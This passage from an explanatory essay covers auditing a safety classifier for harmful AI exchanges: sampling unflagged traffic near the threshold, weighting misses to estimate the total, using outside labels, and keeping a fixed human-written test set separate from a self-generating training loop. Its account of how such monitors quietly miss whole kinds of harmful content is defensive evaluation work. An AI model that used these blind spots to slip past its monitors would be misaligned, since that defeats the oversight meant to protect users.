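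The main obstacle is the amount of reviewing required. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches 82 of them, reviewers have to read about 55,000 unflagged exchanges, on average, to find one miss. If they read 30,000 and find none, the harmful share of unflagged exchanges could still be as high as one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is more than five times the true share in this example.

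Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the items that score just below the threshold, much as OpenAI's active learning did. If they read one in ten of those and one in 10,000 of the rest, they can estimate the total number of misses by counting each miss in the first group as 10 and each miss in the second as 10,000. The estimate will be imprecise, but it covers all unflagged traffic.

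Outside labels have the most direct experimental support. Taori and Hashimoto's results suggest that they work well against small errors and poorly against large ones, so a developer should add them in the early rounds. Another company's model may share the classifier's mistakes. Even if it doesn't, Yi and colleagues' theorem implies that a biased outside judge would replace the loop's bias with its own.

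A fixed test set written and labelled by people doesn't change the training data, but it can show that the loop is going wrong. The clearest evidence comes from the bullying study, in which only testing on the children's messages showed how much the classifiers missed. In the two-kind example, even 200 human-written items in realistic proportions would be enough to show the problem. They would include 40 of kind B, and the classifier would catch about 12 of those. Its estimated recall on B would then be between 18% and 45%, far below its 95% on A.

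The developer has to keep the test separate from the loop. If the generator rewrites the test each round, B can disappear from the test and the training data together. Choosing thresholds or training examples based on test results would also gradually inflate the test score. An old test will lack new forms of attack, so the developer should put these in a second set and report the two scores separately. The score on the old set will then still show whether the classifier now misses examples it used to catch.
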